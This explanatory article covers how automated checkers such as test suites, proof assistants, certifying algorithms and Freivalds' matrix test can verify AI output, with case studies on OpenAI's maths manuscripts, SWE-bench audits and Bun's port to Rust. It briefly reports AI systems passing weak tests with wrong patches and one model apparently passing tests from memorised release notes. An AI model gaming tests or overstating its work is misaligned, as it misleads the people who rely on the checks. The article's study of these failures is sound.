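# Using automated checkers to verify AI output that people cannot fully check

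## Why people turn to machines to check AI output

An automated *checker* is an ordinary program or an AI model that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict on whether it is correct. Programmers have used checkers on one another's code for decades. AI systems have made checkers more necessary, because these systems write code, proofs, literature reviews and statistical analyses faster than people can read them. Some of this work is also too long or too difficult for any one person to follow, and people who leave the writing to AI may lose the skills needed to check it.

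### More output than people can read

Programmers who want to change a shared body of code submit the change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

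How much of the rise AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. When He and colleagues compare each developer with coworkers in the same calendar month, their main estimate drops to 1.46 times. The cause hardly matters to reviewers, who face every pull request whatever produced it. Total volume at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

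The company responded by shifting review to machines. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person commented also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, so the amount of careful reading seems not to have grown.

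It is hard to tell from these data whether the code got worse. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not rise as a share of pull requests, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. But He and colleagues point out that a merge rate means little once human and automated reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are also an incomplete measure, because they happen only after somebody has noticed a problem. The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality but does not rule out slower damage. It also comes from a single firm with unlimited tool budgets, so He and colleagues treat the effects as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

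The same problem arose in mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used, and it revised fourteen more. The withdrawals presumably explain why other accounts, such as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, give the total as 719. About 42% of the main results came with a formalisation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. For now, people have to check the rest by reading them.

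Reading the manuscripts is slow. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. By contrast, the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning on an average result, and a company can run many such hours in parallel.

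Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems. Neither account gives much reason to trust the manuscripts that nobody has examined yet. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean check.

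Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company had come closer to that in an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where the model formalised all ten arguments. Formalising also takes machine time. For a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI reported about 88 hours of work on the solution and a further 17 on formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Machine checking can therefore fall behind too, though it is easier to buy more machine time than to train more number theorists.

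### Output that experts cannot follow

More reviewers would relieve a backlog, but they would not help with a text that even the best-qualified reader cannot understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems in the October release and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

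Buzzard says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that there are already mathematics papers with twenty authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole, and this does not alarm him. Someone has followed each part of those papers, but a model's manuscript may contain parts that no person has ever followed.

Readers can also no longer rely on the quality of the writing to judge the quality of the work. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in the same article that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". Kostakos (2026) makes the same point about peer review in general in *Ignore the Writing*. A polished manuscript used to take months of effort, so reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough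 description as a sign of a thorough method. Now that anyone can get competent prose on demand, he proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the writing. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers.

That forecast is supported by an argument but no measurements. But the October release suggests that readers who judge results by the quality of the writing will reject good ones as well as accept bad ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Some of those same manuscripts may well contain correct proofs.

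### The verification paradox

Checking even short, readable output requires knowing enough to judge it. People often use AI for work that they could not do themselves, or could do only slowly. The output is sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check it, which takes much of the knowledge that the tool let them do without. This is the *verification paradox*. The problem may get worse over time, since He and colleagues survey literature suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug its output.

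*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes how a language model reviewed a set of papers that the researchers had chosen. The review seemed competent at first, but it left out eleven of the assigned papers. Even a careful reader could not have discovered this from the review alone. The researchers could because they had the list of papers. They also tried a "push button" approach, in which the model picked the papers too. Someone who used only that approach would have had no list to compare the review with.

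The paradox can be avoided for some tasks, though not all, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. In the same example, once the list of papers exists, finding the missing ones takes no expertise in the subject, and a very simple program could do it. Similarly, a child can confirm that a list of numbers runs from smallest to largest without knowing any method of sorting. It is much harder to confirm that a *program* will sort every possible list, but that case is still simple enough to illustrate the terms used to discuss checking.

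### What a check consists of

Suppose someone who cannot program asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers from smallest to largest. The AI supplies twenty lines of code and says they work on any list, but the program drops repeated numbers, so 3, 1, 3 comes out as 1, 3. The user tries the program on five lists, none of which happens to contain a repeated number, and sees five correct results.

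In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish three parts of such a check. The *claim* is what someone asserts, here that the program sorts any list. The *artefact* is what the checker is given, here the program and five particular lists. The *verdict* is what the checker reports, here five passes. The verdict is accurate, since the program does sort those five lists, but the claim is about every list. A good tool ensures that the verdict is accurate for the artefact, but Eigner and colleagues argue that nothing in the tool ensures that checking the artefact is enough to establish the claim.

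The user now has a *false pass*, a wrong output that the checker accepts. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a correct output that the checker rejects. If the user had miscopied the expected answer for one of the five lists, the checker would have rejected a correct sorting program.

To do better than checking five lists, the user needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy. For every input list, the output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurs there, and no number may be smaller than the one before it. A user might at first specify only the ordering requirement, which the faulty program meets on every list. A program that always returns an empty list meets it too. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the user meant and what the specification states.

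A *sound* checker never accepts an artefact that violates its specification. A program that constructs a mathematical proof covering every possible input can be a sound checker for a statement about all lists, but a set of five test lists cannot. Soundness is relative to the specification. If the specification contained only the first clause, a sound checker would correctly accept the program that drops repeated numbers, and the user would still have a false pass. Soundness also does not limit false alarms, since a checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Practical sound checkers still reject some correct programs because they cannot establish that those programs are correct.

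Finally there is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. For a proof about the sorting program, it includes the software that checks the proof, the compiler that turns the program's text into machine instructions, and the processor that carries them out. The main attraction of this arrangement is that the trusted base does not include the AI that wrote the program. As Eigner and colleagues explain, an untrusted system may search for a proof or a solution while a small trusted checker verifies it, so an error in the search can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The protection is weaker if the AI also translates the user's request into the specification, because the checker will then test the program against any misreading the AI introduced.

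### The kinds of checker

Most of this checking is currently done with five kinds of checker. A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, as the user did with five lists. A *type checker* reads a program without running it and rejects code that mixes up kinds of data, such as a sorting function that returns a single number instead of a list. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, uses a small core program, its *kernel*, to check every logical step of a formal proof, for instance a proof that the sorting program handles every list correctly. A *citation validator* looks up the references in a text to check whether the works exist and, in some cases, whether they support the claims attributed to them. A *critic model* is an AI model that looks for errors in an output, usually another model's, and may or may not detect that the sorting program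 loses repeated numbers.

These tools can prove or refute a precise statement, but a person may still have to decide what the statement was meant to say. Eigner and colleagues tried three of them on the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the statement is false if 0.37 is an exact figure and true if it is rounded. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB, a package for numerical and symbolic computation, reached no conclusion on either. This was a demonstration, not an evaluation of how well such tools perform. Even after Lean and the Wolfram Language had settled both readings, somebody had to decide which one the author had meant. Anyone checking an AI's output likewise has to work out which part of the checking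 a machine can do and what is left.

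## Deciding which claims a machine can check

Someone deciding whether to use a checker on a claim can ask four questions in order. Can anyone state the claim precisely? Does checking the output take less work than producing it? Does the verdict depend on trusting whoever produced the output? What part of the claim does the check leave out? A checker can't test a claim that nobody can state precisely, and a check that takes as much work as producing the output is rarely worth building.

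### Stating the claim

A piece of AI output usually contains several claims, some far easier to state precisely than others. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) therefore sorts engineering work one small unit at a time instead of deciding whether to trust an AI system as a whole. If an ordinary program can test a unit's output against a written specification, AI may produce the output and the program accepts or rejects it. If people can evaluate only a sample of outputs, a statistical estimate of how often accepted outputs are wrong may be enough. Otherwise, an authorised person has to decide. Some units stay with established software or involve no AI.

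Tan applied this scheme to the analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Only one of the 17 units of work combined AI generation with an automatic check. In that unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that constructs the spar's shape, and a checker measured the resulting holes, outlines and areas. Ten units relied on human judgement, with AI drafting or advising. The other six stayed with existing software, although they were at least as precise as the drawing. One of them compares calculated stresses with permitted limits. A program that checked an AI's comparison would have to make the same comparison itself, so in such cases it is simpler to use the program's answer.

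### Why checking can cost less than producing

Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it, because producing it can involve searching through many candidates. Someone solving a sudoku may try and abandon dozens of placements, but can check the finished grid by reading its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Checking can take less work even when there is no search, as with multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers.

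Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two 1000 by 1000 matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. The standard method needs 1000 multiplications for each of the product's million entries, so recomputing it takes about a billion. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in 1977. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, set it out as follows:

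1. Make a column r of 1000 entries, choosing 0 or 1 for each by the toss of a coin.
2. Multiply C by r.
3. Multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with the column from step 2.

Each trial of the test multiplies a matrix by a column three times. Each of these products takes a million multiplications, so a trial takes about 3 million. The two resulting columns always match if C is correct, and match with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong.

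*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives a short argument for that limit. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d. Once every coin except the one that multiplies d has been tossed, that last coin determines whether d is added to its row's total. The two possible totals differ by d, so at least one of them is nonzero and exposes the error. The argument holds whether one entry of C is wrong or all million are.

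Twenty independent trials therefore miss an error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of recomputing.

The random column r lets Freivalds' test catch errors that comparing totals can miss. Ji and colleagues describe a check that compares only the totals of the rows and columns. In their example the true product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Swapping its columns gives a wrong answer, with rows (6, 5) and (6, 7), but the row totals are still 11 and 13 and both column totals are still 12. Freivalds' test catches the swap whenever r picks out a single column. The checker should draw r only after receiving C, because a dishonest producer who knew r could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

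According to Chen, a method that must never be wrong cannot achieve this saving. Chen counts each step of exact arithmetic and concludes that the number of steps needed for error-free checking grows with the size of the matrices at essentially the same rate as the number needed to multiply them. However, generative AI developed the core of Chen's proof, and Chen asks others to verify it independently.

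One of OpenAI's October manuscripts lowers the known theoretical growth rate of the work needed to multiply two n by n matrices from about n^2.37 to n^2.25, though *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the manuscript gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Checking the product with Freivalds' test takes work that grows only as n². But this saving disappears if the original task is to multiply a matrix by a single column. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations that someone else runs, points out that the test then takes about as much computation as the multiplication.

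### Checking without trusting the producer

Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the producer. Other claims are harder to check from the answer alone. If a program reports that a problem has no solution, the user has nothing to examine and must either trust the program or repeat its search.

A *certifying algorithm* avoids this difficulty. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines it as an algorithm that supplies, with each output, an easily verified proof, called a certificate or witness, that no bug has corrupted that output. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits Freivalds' test with pioneering this area of research.

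Mehlhorn's talk *Certifying Algorithms* uses the example of deciding whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that linked points always differ. This is equivalent to asking whether guests can be seated at two tables so that no two enemies share one. The certificate for a yes answer is a seating plan, and the certificate for a no answer is a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Anyone who seats the ring's members alternately at the two tables will find that the last has to sit with the first, who is an enemy. Either certificate is easy to check without knowing how the program found it.

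Certificates can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a program pairs up colleagues who are able to work together and claims to have made as many pairs as possible. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) discusses a certificate for this kind of claim. It marks out n₁ individuals and some separate groups, with sizes n₂, n₃ and so on, such that every workable pair either includes one of the individuals or lies inside one group. Nobody can belong to two pairs, so no arrangement can contain more than

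n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

pairs, where the brackets mean rounding down. With two individuals and groups of three and five, the limit is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If the program has produced five pairs, its answer is the best possible.

The checker for such a certificate can be far simpler than the program it checks. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of a complex algorithm in LEDA, a software library built around certifying algorithms, whose checker fits on a single page. A page of code is short enough for someone to prove correct. The proof must show that the checker accepts only valid certificates and that a valid certificate guarantees a correct answer. A rejection doesn't prove the answer wrong, because the certificate alone may be faulty.

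*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes a kind of checker that does not require the program to supply a certificate. According to an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, such a checker tests one answer by running the same program on several related inputs. Suppose a program reports that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the program which network the shuffled copy came from. If the structures differ, a correct program always identifies the right network. If they are the same, the copy contains no clue and the program can only guess, so each round exposes the error with probability 1/2, as in Freivalds' test.

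With any of these methods, the user still has to trust the checker. Tan points out that it doesn't matter who wrote a checker if someone has proved it sound. Without a proof, developing the checker separately provides some reassurance. The wing spar checker had no such proof, so Tan tested it on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of an approved design, and withheld its code from the AI that wrote the drawing program.

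### Finding what the check leaves out

The AI-written spar program passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. The checks showed that the shape met the written dimensions within set tolerances. They did not cover whether the shape suited the analysis, which Tan determined by reviewing it in person.

A later step showed how a specification can miss something nobody anticipated. Engineers calculate stress by dividing an object into a mesh of small pieces, and at some sharp corners the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. Tan expected this where the spar was clamped and wrote a rule that excluded that region from the main stress measure. In the run, the highest stress outside the excluded region appeared at the opposite end, where the load was applied, and it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals as the mesh became finer. Both figures were well below the permitted 469,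 but the software withheld a pass because the change was larger than the rule allowed, and Tan had to judge the result. This was better than a false pass, and it happened because Tan had required, before seeing any results, that the stress settle as the mesh became finer.

Dividing a claim between machine and human can also leave gaps. If a reviewer looks only at what the specification omits, anything missing from both the specification and the reviewer's instructions goes unchecked. Someone therefore has to compare both with the original request. No general method can prove that an informal request and its formal version mean the same thing.

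### Where machine checking stops

Sometimes the claim is clear but nobody knows the right answer. Testing a program requires an *oracle*, a way to tell whether its output is correct. For the sorting program in the previous section, the user could work out the expected lists by hand. Nobody can do this for a program that simulates next century's climate, and this difficulty is called the *test oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that a program is untestable if no oracle exists or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice.

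Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed partial substitutes for knowing a program's correct output in 2015. These include comparing the program with another version and testing a relation that correct answers must satisfy. For example, the shortest route between two towns should never become shorter when the user adds a compulsory stop. A route planner that breaks this rule has a bug, but one that follows it may still return wrong routes.

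*Rice's theorem* sets a different limit, which applies even when the specification is perfect. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a programmer can turn any program P into a larger program that first runs P and then sorts a list correctly. The larger program sorts the list exactly when P finishes. A perfect checker of sorting programs could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

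The theorem means that an automatic checker of all programs must sometimes accept a wrong program, reject a right one or fail to answer. It is still possible to prove that one particular sorting program works, or to check that a single list is in order. Checking each output as it appears avoids the problem, but it gives no assurance about future outputs.

Some claims have no agreed specification. Two competent people can disagree about whether a design is good or a study matters without either having made a mistake. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the study, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000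 of model credits for each question, and further computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing a script that reproduced their results. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A machine can confirm that each experiment ran and produced the stated numbers, but that doesn't establish whether the experiments were worth running. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, a simple requirement that any program that counts pages could have checked.

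AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the most serious ones among minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether this shows good judgement, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same.

This is limited evidence about what AI can do in general, because it covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test Anthropic's strongest model. A better agent might produce better research, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was good. Human experts are unreliable at this too. When NeurIPS sent the same papers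 to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Sorting everyday outputs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current methods can check a model's claims against documents but cannot verify the reasoning patterns and judgement it learned in training. This goes too far for answers that come with certificates, since a checker can confirm the answer without knowing how the model reached it. The argument applies better to a legal brief, where software can confirm that the cited cases exist but has no specification for how a good lawyer would weigh them.

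The table sorts ten outputs by the main claim a user would want to rely on. A different claim about the same output could belong in another category.

| Output | Main claim | Machine-checkable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The total follows from the given figures | Fully | An ordinary program can recompute it |
| Staff rota | Every shift meets the listed rules | Fully | A program can test each shift against each rule |
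| Formal proof | It proves the formal statement | Fully | A proof assistant checks every step |
| Refactored function (code rewritten to be clearer) | It behaves as before and is easier to read | Partly | Tests or proofs can compare behaviour, but readers judge clarity |
| Statistical analysis | The data support the conclusion | Partly | Software can rerun the numbers, but someone must judge whether the method fits the question |
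| Summary | It is accurate and keeps what matters | Partly | Software can match names and figures to the source, but importance depends on the reader |
| Legal brief | The authorities are real and support the argument | Partly | Software can find the cases and compare quotations, but lawyers dispute how cases apply |
| Strategy memo | The company should follow this plan | Not | The answer depends on the company's goals and on events that have not happened |
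| Logo design | The design is good | Not | People have no agreed specification of a good design |
| Assessment of a study | The study matters | Not | Experts disagree about importance even when they accept the results |

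## Test suites as checkers of AI-written code

A machine can check that rewritten code behaves as before only if somebody has recorded how it should behave. A test suite records this as examples, each pairing an input with the answer the test's author expects. Tests take few resources to run and require no mathematics, so they are usually the first checker programmers apply to AI-written code.

### What a passing test establishes

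Suppose an AI writes a function to identify leap years, but the function only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A programmer tests it on 2023 and 2024, and both tests pass because it correctly returns no and yes. It would also return yes for 1900, which is wrong because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

The two passing tests show only that the function is right about 2023 and 2024, just as five correctly sorted lists did not show that the sorting program worked on every list.

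Adding tests doesn't necessarily help. The faulty function is right about every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing all 199 of them would find nothing. It is wrong about three years in every 400. Testing 100 randomly chosen years would miss all of the wrong ones with probability (397/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%, and testing 400 would still miss them about 5% of the time. Someone who knows the rule about centuries can find the error with a single test.

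*Test adequacy* is the question of whether a suite tests enough. One common measure is *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning that the tests never run some of the code, but high coverage is much less informative. The leap-year function is one line long, so the test for 2023 alone gives it 100% coverage.

### Finding better tests

The simplest improvement is to choose inputs where the rule changes, such as 1900 and 2000, but this only works if the tester knows the rule.

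In *property-based testing*, the programmer instead specifies a property that every correct program must have, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. Nobody has to work out each answer by hand, but the choice of property matters. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a year and the year 400 years later should get the same answer. The faulty function has this property because 400 is divisible by 4. Any 400 consecutive years should also contain exactly 97 leap years, and the faulty function fails this test immediately because it counts 100.

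A programmer can also compare the new program with a *reference implementation*, an existing program that people trust. Checking the leap-year function against a standard calendar library for every year from 1 to 9999 would expose the error almost instantly. The method is most useful when the new program is a faster version or a translation of the old one. But any bug in the reference counts as correct behaviour.

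*Fuzzing* requires no expected answers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes and similar failures. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them to make more inputs. Fuzzing works well for programs that read files from untrusted sources, where an unusual input can cause serious damage. It would not find the leap-year error, because the function returns its wrong answer for 1900 without crashing.

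### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects errors by planting them in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. A changed copy is called a mutant, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. The *mutation score* is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that behave differently from the original.

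A correct leap-year function returns true if the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. The table lists six mutants of this function and a year that exposes each.

| Change to the function | A year that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Replace "and" with "or" | 2023 |
| Replace 4 with 5 | 2024 |
| Replace "or" with "and" | 2024 |
| Delete "and not by 100" | 1900 |
| Delete "or if it divides by 400" | 2000 |
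| Replace 400 with 200 | 1800 |

A suite containing only 2023 and 2024 kills three of the six mutants, a score of 50%. Adding 1900 and 2000 raises the score to five of six, or 83%. The surviving mutant wrongly accepts 1800 as a leap year but handles 1900 and 2000 correctly, and those are the two years a careful programmer would probably think of first. Adding 1800 raises the score to 100%.

Some mutants are impossible to kill. For example, replacing 100 with 25 doesn't change the function's answer for any year, because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100. The score should exclude this mutant, but by Rice's theorem, no program can recognise every such case.

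A test suite can also get a perfect score when the program is wrong. Mutation testing changes the code that exists, so it can't reveal a rule that the programmer left out. The function that only checks division by 4 has no century rule to alter. Tests on years between 1901 and 2099 could kill all of its mutants without revealing that it is wrong about 1900.

### Wrong code that passes

Researchers have measured how often weak tests let wrong AI-written code through. An early example is EvalPlus, a system for generating additional tests that *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced. It took HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and produced many more inputs, some by asking a language model and some by altering existing inputs. (This is different from mutation testing, which alters the program.)

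The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that EvalPlus made the test set 81 times larger, and that the models' pass@k scores then fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes the tests. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the evaluation covered 14 models, including GPT-4. All of these models are now obsolete, but the drop in scores still shows that the original tests accepted incorrect code.

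Later studies used SWE-bench, which consists of real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a fix, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the tests from the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, while others check that the rest of the project still works. The model doesn't see the tests. Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened for unfair tests.

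*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates tests on which the AI's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. As with any comparison against a reference implementation, a difference need not be an error. In 27.3% of cases, for example, the AI's patch changed more behaviour than the developers' patch did, which could be harmless. The study judged 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently to be certainly incorrect. The share among all passing patches is lower, because many showed no difference.

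A program can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, including 265 that had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

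The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their judgement was an imperfect standard. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would score 50%. The corrected maintainer scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

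Only some of these rejections count as false passes. In those cases, the patch failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, both of which tests are supposed to catch. Other patches were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests had never checked. Adding more tests of the program's behaviour would not close this specification gap.

METR's result may also overstate the problem for current systems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt, without the chance to respond to feedback that human contributors normally get. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected patches, but somebody would still have to notice what needed fixing.

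### Correct code that fails

Tests also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

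In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three.

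These rates apply to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. About 82 of those problems were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not examine the other 362. METR found far fewer false alarms. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. The two results are compatible because METR did not select problems for suspected flaws, and its sample is small enough that the true rate could be several times higher.

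Flawed tests can also reward a model for remembering the software rather than for programming well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible from their descriptions. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had added this parameter, so it had apparently seen the release notes in training. A capable programmer who did not know about the parameter would have failed the tests.

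OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

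Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers chose inadequate testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. Even an elaborate AI review, it seems, can underestimate how much a test suite leaves out. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so those models must have passed some of the broken ones.

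OpenAI says many tests are overly strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every correct solution. An ordinary software project can have the same problem when an AI's correct solution differs from the one its tests were written for.

### The port of Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The account is not neutral, because Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But it gives unusually detailed evidence of how much a good test suite can support.

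The change added over a million lines, too many for one person to read. Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in and could check both versions. Willison (2026) notes that this allowed AI agents to automate much of the initial port.

On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 in an early run to 23 two days later. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on six platforms. The team had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked that the tests had really run. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

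By 8 July the team knew of 19 errors that the port had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, for example, an instruction inside a debugging check ran in every version of the program. Rust removes the equivalent check, and any instruction inside it, from the version that users receive, so that version sometimes failed while the developers' debugging version still worked. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

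After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing for the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The fuzzer has run them 100 billion times, and this has led to about 15 proposed fixes, though Sumner does not say how many of these bugs were new. The first stable release of the Rust version followed on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) reported 202 more fixed issues. That total mixes different kinds of problem, so it can't be used to count the port's errors.

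In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project, objects to the argument from tests. He asks why the suite let so many bugs through in the old code if it was good enough to catch errors in a million lines of new code. Sumner's own reason for the port was a long list of crashes and memory leaks that had reached users while the suite was in use.

This is a good objection to the claim that Bun is correct. It weakens less the claim that the new version behaves like the old one, which is what Sumner needed before merging. A suite can support that claim even if both versions share bugs. The port copied at least one old error, which could make the program write past the end of a block of memory. The error had been silent, but in Rust it caused a visible crash.

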